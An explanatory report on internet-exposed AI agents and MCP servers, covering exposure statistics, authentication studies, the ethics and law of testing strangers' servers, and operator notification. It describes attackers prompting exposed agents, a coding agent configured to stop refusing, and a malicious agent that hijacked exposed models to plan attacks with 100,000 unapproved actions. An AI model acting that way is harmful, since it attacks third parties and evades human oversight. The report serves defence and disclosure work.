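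### Reachable, open, vulnerable or compromised

"Exposed" can mean that strangers can reach an agent, that it requires no login, that it runs a version with a known flaw, or that someone has already broken into it. These claims need different evidence, but reports often treat them as the same. For example, Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* presented SecurityScorecard's count of reachable instances as a count of vulnerable ones.

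A single reply is enough to show that an agent is reachable. All the totals in the table are claims of this kind.

To show that an agent is open without a login, someone has to try connecting without credentials. Most of the panels Censys saw in January required a token, but neither Censys nor MITRE reports how many opened without one. None of the large OpenClaw counts therefore shows how many agents a stranger could have used without credentials.

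Panels with the Moltbot name may still have the no-login mode. Developers removed it from the code in late January, and Cruz found the change in the release notes of the first version called OpenClaw, the project's next name. Bitsight saw the number of Moltbot panels keep rising after that name change and could not explain why.

A login doesn't make an agent safe, either. Cruz tested a copy of OpenClaw that Bitsight controlled and found that it accepted the single letter "a" as a token, though a scan would have recorded its panel as protected.

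A scanner can often use version details in an agent's reply to identify whether it runs a vulnerable version. Censys found that about 77,000 of the 114,000 n8n deployments ran versions affected by at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. Sabin notes that this doesn't establish whether attackers could exploit those deployments. For instance, a flaw may affect only a feature that the operator has switched off, or exploiting it may require a login.

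*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* claims more than its evidence supports. Hunt.io described more than 17,500 panels as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, the malicious-link flaw, but it identified them by page title without checking their versions. Almost 9% of them had the OpenClaw name and had probably received the fix, because SecurityScorecard dates that name to 29 January, the day the fix was released. Hunt.io also says the flaw lets anyone on the network download stored keys, which conflicts with the accounts from SecurityScorecard and MITRE.

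To show that an agent is compromised, investigators need evidence of a break-in, such as unfamiliar programs on the machine or stolen data for sale. A scan of the login page rarely provides this, because an attacker who wants to keep using the agent has good reason to leave the panel looking normal.

### What "63% vulnerable" measures

In its February announcement, SecurityScorecard said that 63% of the OpenClaw deployments it observed were vulnerable. It also flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine from elsewhere. The 63% must measure something other than exposure to remote code execution, because 12,812 is only 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses.

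News reports did not make clear what the 63% figure meant. Infosecurity Magazine called the 63% "vulnerable", while SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) called them "exploitable", which is a stronger claim. The later edition of SecurityScorecard's article omits the figure and does not define it.

The most plausible explanation is that 63% was the share running an outdated version. Samer interprets it this way in *40,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed, And the Number Is Growing*, but gives no basis. SecurityScorecard found 18,328 panels with the Clawdbot or Moltbot name, which it took as a sign of missing security patches. That is 63.9% of the 28,663 addresses, which offers some support for this explanation. The match may be a coincidence, since the company elsewhere divided the same number of panels by a different total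 and got 78%.

The later edition instead gives 35.4%, which mixes units by dividing 15,200 flagged instances by 42,900 addresses. The same article links 53,300 exposed instances to earlier breaches, so there must have been at least that many. If the figures come from the same update, at most 29% of instances were flagged.

Even if an instance was flagged, a stranger could not necessarily take it over just by connecting to it. SecurityScorecard names three serious flaws, all fixed on 29 January. Exploiting the first, CVE-2026-25253, requires the owner to click a link. The second is in OpenClaw's Mac app. The third lets commands escape from the isolated container where the agent runs them, so an attacker first needs some way to influence those commands.

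A more direct measurement comes from the security researcher Maor Dayan, who identified 42,665 exposed instances and actively verified 5,194 of them (about 12%) as vulnerable, according to the IT company Conscia. The true share could be higher if Dayan did not test every instance.

### Evidence that attackers use exposed agents

SecurityScorecard's links to earlier breaches are poor evidence that anyone had attacked these agents. It linked 549 instances to previous breach activity in its first announcement and 53,300 in the later edition. SecurityScorecard says a link means that the organisation hosting the instance appears in records of past breaches. Most of the agents were on rented servers, where that organisation may be a cloud company with many customers. SecurityScorecard also linked some addresses to known hacking groups, but it called this "an intelligence signal, not proof of direct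 operation".

There is better evidence that attackers look for such systems. On 31 March, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's default port and classified 3,282 of them as malicious, according to CyberDesserts. Other software uses the same port, so some of this traffic may have been unrelated to OpenClaw.

Honeypots, decoys that imitate an unprotected service and record what visitors do, show more of what attackers want. Cruz quotes the operator of one OpenClaw honeypot, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried to manipulate the language model with prompts. More skilled ones instead sent commands to the gateway, using functions from OpenClaw's code, which suggests they had studied it.

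Attackers also use exposed models for their own work. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy model servers to power other tools. Two of the tools were automated systems for finding and testing security weaknesses, and the third was a coding agent with instructions meant to stop it from refusing requests. The owner of a real server would have paid for this work, and the attacks would have been harder to trace to the people behind them.

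For 90 days, the security company Wiz ran decoys of several AI products, including LiteLLM, Langflow and MCP servers. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Target AI Infrastructure With RCE, Prompt Injection and API Key Theft* (2026), attackers adapted their methods to the products. They combined known flaws in the servers with instructions for agents to run commands and look for keys.

In October 2026, Symantec described a malicious agent that automated much of this. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent looked for exposed model servers, AI gateways and MCP servers and used their models to plan further attacks. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing credentials and controlling hijacked machines. Symantec's researchers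 thought that none of the techniques were new, but that combining them would let less skilled people run large attacks.

Symantec obtained the instructions because the agent sent them to a honeypot that it mistook for a free model. The honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the discovery shows what somebody built the agent to do and that they were using it, but not how many real systems it broke into. The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from all outside visitors, including this agent.

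Attackers have broken into real AI systems. According to Censys, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists four Langflow flaws and one LiteLLM flaw in its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into several products. In a copy of RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions from a company's documents, the attackers added code to capture the keys for model providers as people entered them. In Kestra, a workflow tool, they installed cryptocurrency-mining software and then collected data. Microsoft thinks they probably got into Kestra through the exposed service, but it does not attribute the RAGFlow intrusion to a particular flaw.

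Finding an attacker on a machine that runs an AI product doesn't prove that the product let them in. Darktrace investigated cryptocurrency mining on a server that ran LiteLLM. The server's remote-login service was also open to the whole internet, and Darktrace thinks the attacker probably guessed a password there, but could not confirm it. Closing LiteLLM's interface would not have stopped such an attack.

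It is similarly unclear whether the best-known OpenClaw case involved an exposed panel. Simonovich documented a 22 February offer on a criminal forum to sell access to a British chief executive's computer for $25,000. According to VentureBeat, the main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held private conversations, keys for a trading account and access to the company's production database. The case shows how valuable an agent can be to an intruder, but neither account establishes how the seller got in.

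## Confirming a finding without harm or unlawful access

A reply to a scan shows that a service is online, but rarely what a stranger could do with it. Finding out means interacting with the service, usually without its operator's permission. More interaction gives better evidence, but also makes the finder more likely to damage something, see private data or break the law.

### Levels of contact with a stranger's server

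| Contact | What it proves | Risk to the operator and third parties | Risk to the finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an existing scan database | A scanner got a certain reply from that address on a certain date | None beyond the original scan | Very low, though the record may be out of date |
| Loading a public page | The service is online now and appears to be a certain program | Negligible for a single visit | Low if the page is plainly meant for visitors |
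| Completing a protocol handshake | The service really uses the protocol, and may or may not ask for a login at this stage | Slight extra load, and possibly a security alert | Low, but the operator may complain to the finder's internet provider |
| Listing tools | The server describes its tools to strangers | The descriptions may reveal internal systems | Moderate, because the finder now holds details the operator may have thought private |
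| Calling a tool | A stranger can use that tool | The call may reveal personal data, change records, send messages or cost money | High without permission |
| Sending an attack input | The service has a particular flaw | The input may damage data, crash the service or expose other people's records | Highest, because the finder has deliberately tried to defeat the service's rules |

An MCP connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange the protocol version and features they support. The client can then request the tool list, which gives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Some servers answer both requests from anyone and require credentials only when someone calls a tool, so seeing the list doesn't prove that strangers can use the tools.

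Calling a tool is much riskier than listing it. A tool's name and description are only its developer's account of what it does. A tool that appears to fetch a report might also email it to a customer, and one that passes a question to a language model spends the owner's money.

Attack inputs give the best evidence of a flaw in a product, but the finder can often get the same evidence by installing the product and attacking their own copy. This doesn't work for software the finder can't obtain, or for a mistake that exists only in one operator's settings.

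A finder should stop at the lowest level of access that confirms the exposure. The researcher who took control of an OpenClaw container in January 2026 could have warned the owner as soon as the panel opened without a password.

### Zhou and colleagues' tests with their own accounts

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two databases of internet scans, FOFA and Shodan, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 distinct combinations of address and port. Their script then attempted a handshake with each one, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false match.

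The total probably counts some deployments more than once. When the team examined 1,118 of the servers more closely, it discarded 387 as redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same service.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key, a fixed secret that the operator gives to users. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

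The team then looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold anything sensitive. One let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use. The researchers reported the exposure and obtained a vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-61510, which is unusual for one operator's mistake.

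Zhou and colleagues don't say how many open servers they sampled, so the case doesn't show how common such leaks are. The case also shows why it is hard to confirm a leak without seeing private data. A tool description may suggest that a database holds customer records, but somebody has to query it to learn whether the customers are real.

The rest of the study tested OAuth logins. After a user approves access, the login service sends a temporary code to a return address, and the agent's software exchanges the code for a token. Many login services let new software register itself and choose the return address. If the service accepts any address, an attacker can register one they control and send the victim a link. If the victim approves the request, the code goes to the attacker, who may then be able to take over the account.

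Of the 119 servers tested, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous registrant. Eighty-one didn't properly enforce PKCE, a check that ties the code to the software that requested it. On 72, the approval page didn't show the user where the code would go. Every server had at least one flaw, and nine of the flaws the team reported received CVE identifiers.

This result doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed. The 119 servers are about 5% of the 2,428 that use OAuth. The team chose them from servers that let software register itself, which is where the most common flaw occurs. It also left out 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing, so the sample probably excludes some of the best-protected ones.

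The team's software raised 379 alerts. Researchers checked each by hand, confirming 325 and rejecting 54. The published counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, ten more than the confirmed total, but the difference is too small to affect the main findings.

Many of these tests used attack inputs, the highest level of contact, but the researchers limited the harm by logging in with their own accounts and replaying login codes only in sessions they controlled. If completing an attack would have meant taking over a real person's account, they stopped after confirming the weakness and tried the full attack only in a controlled environment. They still affected other people's systems slightly, since registering software with a login service normally leaves a new entry there.

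### Padilla's attack inputs on live servers

In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent security researcher Padilla sent attack inputs to the tools themselves. Padilla gathered candidates from eleven sources, including scan databases, public certificate records, code repositories and directories of MCP servers, and confirmed 640 distinct servers through four rounds of handshakes between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla then ran an automated program against 414 of them. Among other things, the program tried to run commands, change database queries and make servers fetch addresses on their internal networks.

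The work led to 68 advisories; at the time of writing, 19 were public and 49 were under embargo. One described a document-search server that inserted users' text directly into a database query. An altered search produced a much larger response than a normal one, which showed that the input had changed the query. The maintainer released a patch.

The evidence for another advisory is weaker. A document-processing server had a tool that would fetch any web address. Padilla pointed it at the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that can give out credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request, and Padilla took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the service. But metadata services normally answer almost immediately, and a blocked connection can also cause a long delay. The tool did accept addresses it should have refused,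 and the fix restricted it to approved sites, but the delay doesn't establish that anyone could have obtained credentials.

Padilla's counts for each type of flaw, such as the 38 servers the program flagged for command injection, are less reliable than the advisories, which are the only findings Padilla verified manually. Padilla has not measured how often the program is wrong and asks readers to treat the counts as estimates. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 14% of the automated alerts were false. Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server, based on details such as their names and descriptions, which don't show what the tools would do if called.

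Working alone, Padilla built the scanner and the testing program, judged the results and wrote the paper. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and has released the testing program so that others can repeat the work. They will find it hard to check the same servers, since 41.6% of those confirmed on 21 July no longer responded three days later.

A second author might also have caught some of the paper's errors. The paper says that Zhou and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities to vendors, but their abstract mentions nine CVE identifiers obtained through disclosure. It also says that all 68 advisories had an embargo of at least 90 days. But 19 of them were already public about ten weeks into the research, so at least some must have been published in under 90 days.

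### Why the two studies report such different rates

Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers (380 of 414) lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a token or API key, so this figure doesn't measure how many servers anyone could use without credentials. Padilla blurs the difference in the discussion by calling 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
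|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credentials required | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's servers were therefore more likely to lack OAuth but less likely to be fully open. The 22.8% figure comes from the 21 July round, when 106 of 464 servers let strangers call tools without credentials.

The way Padilla selected servers probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' OAuth percentages. The scanner confirmed a server only if the handshake succeeded, and it excluded servers that returned an authentication error from further testing. A server that uses OAuth in the standard way rejects the first request and returns directions for logging in. Padilla's method would have removed many such servers before calculating the percentage, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted them.

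The figures for fully open servers may differ because the researchers used different tests for openness. Padilla counted servers that accepted direct tool calls without credentials. Zhou and colleagues describe a handshake in their script but don't mention tool calls. If the script didn't make any, their 40.55% may include servers that require credentials for tool calls.

The studies also drew on different sources. Padilla used public directories and package registries as well as scan databases, so the sample may contain more servers whose developers wanted strangers to find them. The two months between the papers could also matter. The safest conclusion is that a substantial minority of the servers in each sample required no credentials. Neither percentage applies to all MCP servers, many of which run only on their users' own computers.

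Requiring a token doesn't always keep people out. Padilla reports that the static tokens described in the advisories were often predictable or empty, but also says that the study involved no attempts to use credentials. Both can be true if the tokens appeared in published code, though the paper doesn't explain how Padilla learned about them. The method matters because guessing a token is an attempt to get past a barrier, which is harder to defend legally than connecting to a server that requires no token.

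### Does public access amount to permission?

Padilla defends the study by saying that the servers were publicly reachable without authentication and that no personal data was collected or retained. Padilla also appeals to the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to the ethics of computer research published by the US Department of Homeland Security. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest, and Padilla discusses all of them except justice.

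Respect for persons normally requires researchers to ask for consent, but Padilla has a reasonable case for not asking every operator. An outsider often knows only a server's network address, and many of the servers disappeared within days. Some developers had also advertised their servers in public directories, so they presumably expected strangers to call the tools.

But a server can be reachable without its owner having agreed to let outsiders use it. The company whose customer records Zhou and colleagues found had also put its server online without a login, but by mistake. An outsider can't reliably tell such a server from one left open on purpose. Even a developer who advertises a search tool has invited people to search, not to send inputs designed to break it. The people whose records are in the database haven't agreed to let outsiders see them.

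Beneficence means minimising harm and weighing it against the likely benefits. Padilla ran no tests designed to overload servers, and each of the three flaws described in detail led to a fix, which can protect everyone who updates the software. Attackers already probe these systems without permission, so refusing to test them doesn't keep them safe.

The promise that no data was kept addresses only part of the possible harm. In the database test, the server sent extra records to Padilla's computer, although Padilla measured the size of the response without reading it. Padilla couldn't have known beforehand what would come back or whether the altered query might change something. The paper is also inconsistent about its precautions. According to the ethics section, Padilla limited connections to three at a time on shared hosting platforms and one for standalone addresses, but according to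 the methods section, probing of all other domains was unrestricted by default.

The principle of justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits. Many of the developers were individuals with no security staff, so an accidental crash or deletion could have taken them a long time to recover from. They also got free security testing that they might never have paid for. Padilla could have argued this but left the principle out.

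Respect for law and public interest includes checking what the law allows and being open about methods. Padilla was open about the methods and reported the flaws to maintainers, but neither study's ethics section discusses computer-access law or mentions approval by an ethics board. A board might have asked whether the researchers could get the same evidence with less risk.

In many cases, Padilla could probably have installed the software on a private machine and attacked it there, because the advisories name the packages and affected versions. Padilla argues that live testing finds problems that reading source code doesn't. That is a good reason to run the software, but it only justifies attacking a stranger's copy if the problem depends on how that copy is set up. Padilla's argument is therefore a much better defence of live handshakes and tool list requests than of sending attack inputs.

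Permission also allows deeper tests. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM researchers' tests of two proprietary agent products. For one, an assistant that fixes software bugs, the researchers received the source code and a copy of the system separate from the live service. They took control of the container where the assistant ran and found that it could reach storage holding copies of other users' code. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Padilla could responsibly have gone that far on a stranger's server.

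### United States: authorisation and good faith

A careful test can still be illegal. The finder, the server and the operator may also be in three different countries, each with its own laws.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's permitted access. The US Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the part of its manual on applying the Act, limits when federal prosecutors should bring charges. They should charge someone with access without authorisation only if nobody entitled to give permission had authorised that person under any circumstances, and the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

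The manual also tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The person must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

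Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts, which fits this description well. Padilla had a similar purpose but sent attack inputs to strangers' live databases, and a prosecutor could question whether that was designed to avoid any harm.

The law is least clear when a service doesn't require a password. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links parts of the policy to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. The court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but didn't settle whether only technical barriers count as gates. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that the ban on access without authorisation likely doesn't apply to web pages open to everyone. Neither case involved a private service that its owner had opened by mistake.

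A missing password makes it harder, but not impossible, to prove that the finder knew the access was unauthorised. According to the US Department of Justice, prosecutors can point to a protection that failed, a clear warning, or the finder's words and behaviour. Someone who tells a colleague that an owner has obviously left a private inbox open, and then reads the messages, has provided evidence that they knew the access was unauthorised. The department also takes the view that an unambiguous written demand to stop ends any earlier permission.

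The policy dates from May 2022 and was still in the manual in May 2026. It gives researchers no right they can enforce in court and doesn't bind state prosecutors. As Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* explains, the policy has no effect on civil claims under the Act, so an operator could still sue. A vendor's promise not to take legal action helps with the vendor's own systems, but the vendor can't give permission on behalf of everyone who runs the software.

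### United Kingdom: no password needed for an offence

UK law offers finders less protection. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor consent from someone who has that right.

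Neither provision requires the person to bypass a security barrier, so entering an open control panel can be an offence. The finder could argue that the operator implicitly consented by putting the service online. That argument is persuasive for an ordinary website or an advertised MCP server, but much less so for a page that controls somebody's email.

In December 2025, the UK security minister Dan Jarvis promised researchers a statutory defence, one written into law that they could rely on in court. In May 2026, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the proposal, that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. It would protect only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, of whom there were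 about 300.

Under those terms, a qualified researcher might be able to run a scan like Zhou and colleagues' first handshakes, but could not then confirm a suspected flaw, even though system owners often demand proof before they act. According to The Record, the government is understood to fear that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, argued that tying the defence to qualifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Many of the people who report flaws are hobbyists, academics or independent researchers.

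Researchers would also have to run the tests personally. The proposal didn't cover AI agents that find and test vulnerabilities by themselves, so it is unclear whether an accredited person could rely on the defence after delegating the work to one.

The UK had still not changed the law by 9 December 2026, when the government launched its National Cyber Action Plan. According to Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*, the plan again promises a defence but doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. The narrow terms reported in May could therefore have changed. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the government had not yet published the bill. Until Parliament passes a defence, a finder in the UK has to rely on consent or on prosecutors deciding that prosecuting would not be in the public interest.

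### European Union: a common minimum and different national laws

The European Union's approach depends more on whether the system was protected. *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires member states to criminalise certain attacks on computer systems. Under *Article 3 Illegal access to information systems*, these include intentional access without right, when committed "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. The directive may therefore not require states to punish someone for connecting to a server that has no login or other protection.

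That doesn't make such access legal throughout the EU. According to a European Parliament summary, the directive sets minimum rules, so a member state can also punish access that involves no security measure. A separate article of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* covers intentionally and without right seriously hindering or interrupting a system, for example by entering or deleting data. This offence doesn't require breaking through any protection, so a finder who deliberately crashes an open server could be charged with it. Data protection law can also apply to reading customer records, whether or not the access was a crime.

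Some countries have added protection for researchers. According to SecurityBrief UK, a British campaign lists Belgium, France, Germany, Malta and Portugal among the countries with clearer safeguards than the UK. Portugal recently created an exemption for cybersecurity research in the public interest.

Germany shows why a finder shouldn't rely on such a list. In August 2026, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's computer science society, was still calling in *Zeit zu handeln* for legal changes and better treatment of volunteer researchers. Its white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), identifies sections 202a to 202c and 303a to 303b of the criminal code as relevant to researchers. Section 202a concerns data with special protection against unauthorised access, so connecting to a server with no login probably falls outside it. Trying an empty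 or easily guessed token is less clearly outside it, because a court might treat even a weak token as protection.

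## Working out whom to notify and reaching them

After confirming an exposure, the finder has to warn someone who can end it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) distinguishes disclosure from notification. Disclosure means telling a vendor about a new flaw in its product. Notification means telling the people who run affected machines about a problem that others already know about. A disclosure usually involves a few vendors, while a notification can involve thousands of people the finder can't identify.

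### Deciding who should hear first

The finder first needs to work out whether the product, the operator or both caused the exposure. Installing a private copy of the product often shows which. If the problem appears with the default settings, the finder should report it privately to the maintainer. If it appears only after somebody switches off the login, the finder should warn the operator of the exposed copy.

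When the developers and the operators are both at fault, a finder needs to notify both but may not need to tell them the same thing. The proxy problem that O'Reilly found in OpenClaw needed a patch from the developers and action from the operators. Before such a patch exists, a finder can explain the flaw to the developers and just advise operators to take their panels off the internet. That protects the operators without describing the flaw to everyone who might see the message.

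Whoever finds an exposed interface next has to work out who can stop the harm fastest, which may not be the person who caused it. If a stranger can open a panel connected to somebody's email, the panel's owner can close it in minutes, but finding the owner may take weeks. The hosting provider can disconnect the server the same day, but that also stops the agent, which the owner may need for work. If the agent has leaked a key for a paid service, the company that issued the key can cancel it without anyone disconnecting the server.

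Finally, the finder must work out who these people are. A service may show a domain name to every visitor, for instance in its encryption certificate, and the domain may lead to a website with contact details. An open panel probably contains the owner's name and address, but looking for them there means reading private data. Typing a warning into the agent's chat window might reach the owner quickly, but it uses the agent without permission, and the agent might act on the text.

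### What each channel can do

| Channel | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Private report in the code repository | Reach the maintainers without making a flaw public | Reach the people who run the software |
| Security contact file on a website | Give the right contact for that site | Help a finder who has only a network address |
| Hosting provider's abuse desk | Identify the customer, forward a warning or disconnect the server | Safely correct the agent's settings |
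| National response team | Pass warnings to networks in its country | Make those networks act |
| CERT/CC | Bring together several vendors that share a flaw | Contact thousands of separate operators |
| Shadowserver | Send daily reports to network owners who subscribe | Reach a subscriber's customer unless the subscriber forwards the report |

Code-hosting sites such as GitHub let maintainers accept private reports, but some maintainers haven't turned this on and publish no other security contact. Websites can name a contact in a security.txt file at a standard location, but few do. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos point out that IP addresses have no equivalent.

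A finder who has only an IP address usually looks it up in WHOIS, the public registration records for domain names and blocks of IP addresses. These records are often wrong. The listed contact may handle complaints about spam and attacks but have no procedure for reports about a customer's unsafe settings.

CERT/CC is most useful when a flaw affects several products, for example through a shared software library. Its VINCE platform lets a finder and many vendors discuss a flaw privately. Disclosure of Trojan Source, a way of hiding malicious changes in source code, began with 13 vendors and reached 19 with the platform's help. VINCE would be of little use to someone with a list of 5,000 misconfigured home servers.

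The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation founded in 2004, scans the internet for security problems and sends the results to response teams, internet providers and other network owners. Anyone who can prove they control a domain or address range can get the reports for free. Researchers can also ask Shadowserver to pass on their own findings, so that network owners don't get separate notifications from every research team.

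Chen and van der Ham-de Vos advise against mass emails to operators and consider Shadowserver the most promising alternative. Their evidence is thin, because the campaign they cite covered millions of misconfigured machines but had no figures yet on how many operators made repairs. The owner of a single rented server is also unlikely to subscribe to Shadowserver, so the report goes to the hosting provider, which may not forward it.

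### Moltbook had one owner and one database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and send each other messages. In January 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site used Supabase, a hosted database service whose customers normally include an access key in the code that visitors' browsers download. This is safe only if the customer also sets rules for which records a visitor may see, which Moltbook had not done.

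The database held about 4.75 million records, including about 35,000 email addresses and login tokens for 1.5 million agents belonging to only about 17,000 people. Strangers could also read 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI accounts.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer by direct message on X |
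| 22:06 | Wiz reported the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secured the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secured private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz found that strangers could still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocked these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz found more open tables, one of them with 29,631 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secured the remaining tables |

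The whole process took 3 hours and 12 minutes from first contact. Wiz doesn't give the time of discovery, but says it reported the problem immediately.

Moltbook's founder was easy to find and used X. The founder also controlled the only copy of the database, so each fix protected every user at once. Wiz kept checking after the first fix. If its researchers had stopped there, the private messages would have stayed open for longer, and strangers could have kept changing posts that thousands of agents read.

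O'Reilly found the same problem independently, so someone who finds an exposure should not assume that nobody else knows. Moltbook had closed the database by the time Fortune (2026) covered the exposure on 2 February. It could also replace its own login tokens in case somebody had copied them. But the account owners had to act on the OpenAI keys in private messages, so they needed a warning as well.

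### Self-hosted agents have owners nobody can name

Nobody could have fixed thousands of self-hosted OpenClaw agents in one evening, because each has its own operator. The registration record for a rented server's address normally names the cloud company rather than the operator. The warning also has to reach the operator quickly, because many servers disappear within three days and another customer may then get the same address.

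Industrial equipment has a similar problem, and its size is better documented. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 internet-exposed hosts running industrial control systems, which operate machinery such as pumps and electrical substations. About 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration record often names the telecommunications company rather than the utility or factory that runs the equipment. The telecommunications company can't change the equipment's settings, and the operator may never hear about the exposure.

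On 30 July 2026, CISA warned that attackers were changing passwords on exposed controllers at water facilities and locking out their operators. Some communities had to boil their water. CISA also warned that operators may not know about every mobile modem a supplier has installed, so their own security scans can miss the equipment.

The 70% figure describes where the equipment is, not how often warnings fail. Some operators on mobile networks can be identified in other ways, and a carrier can forward a message to its subscriber. No equivalent figure exists for AI agents, but the comparison shows why better scanning doesn't solve the problem, because Censys can find the equipment easily and still not know whom to notify.

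A cloud company knows which customer runs a server, and it can often block a port from the internet without shutting the server down. This would cut off public access to many exposed panels and still let the owner reach the machine to fix the settings. However, abuse desks may not do this at a stranger's request, and the results of experiments with websites are discouraging.

### Experiments with mass notification

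In January 2016, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested four ways of warning the owners of 44,790 websites with security flaws (*Hey, You Have a Problem*). They divided the sites at random into five equal groups. They wrote to standard addresses such as security@ and info@ for the first group, to the contacts in domain records for the second, to hosting providers for the third, and to response teams and other coordinators for the fourth. They sent no warning about the fifth group until the experiment ended.

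Nearly all the sites had known flaws in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. After about a month, 25.8% of the notified WordPress sites no longer had the flaw, compared with 23.3% of those that were not notified. Many owners had installed an update or taken their sites down for other reasons.

Writing to domain contacts worked best, with 26.5% of sites fixed, but the channels differed little. USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2016) corrected the improvement for domain contacts from the original paper's 15.4% to 13.8%. Even the corrected figure can mislead because it is relative to the unwarned group's fix rate; the actual gain was about three sites in every hundred.

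Warnings helped more with 925 popular websites that had flaws of their own, which the owners probably didn't know about. In this set, 12.6% of the notified sites were fixed, against about 2% of the others. Part of the difference was luck, because one supplier repaired a script that nine of the notified sites used and none of the others did. Since one repair can fix several sites, a finder should check for a shared cause before writing to each owner.

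Most warnings failed because nobody opened them. Recipients opened only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. When they did open a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%.

Intermediaries often did not pass the warnings on. The five hosting providers with the most affected sites were responsible for 2,082 of them and opened none of the reports. Of 20 national response teams, 18 reacted, but ten of these opened no reports, and Stock and colleagues thought they had probably not forwarded the warnings. One hosting provider threatened to sue the university. Others told customers to fix the flaws quickly or have their websites taken down.

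In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) emailed network operators about exposed industrial equipment, apparent gaps in firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They varied the recipient, the language, the amount of detail and whether the email linked to a website. Detailed emails sent directly to the network's WHOIS contact worked best. But most recipients did nothing, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and repeat messages led to no further repairs.

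The two experiments gave different results on how much to put in the email. Stock and colleagues later sent full details to the owners in their unwarned group. Among owners of WordPress sites, this group fixed fewer sites than those who had received a short message with a link to a report. The longer emails contained several links, which may have triggered spam filters. They were also sent at a different time, so this comparison is weaker than the main experiment. Stock and colleagues also found reminders useful, since more people opened reports after each one.

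In 2017, the same team, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, tried to find out why so many people ignored the warnings. *Didn’t You Hear Me?* describes their experiment, which covered more than 24,000 domains and six kinds of email. Some emails came from a named researcher and others from an automated-looking address. One version had a digital signature, two included the institution's logo, and a friendlier one asked for the right contact before giving any details. Spam filters blocked some messages, and many recipients distrusted the sender or put off the repair even after learning about the problem.

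The team also tried phone calls, letters, web forms and social media, and none looked more promising than email. But they used these methods only for sites whose owners had already ignored the emails. Researchers in a different 2021 campaign compared letters with emails from the start, and letters did much better.

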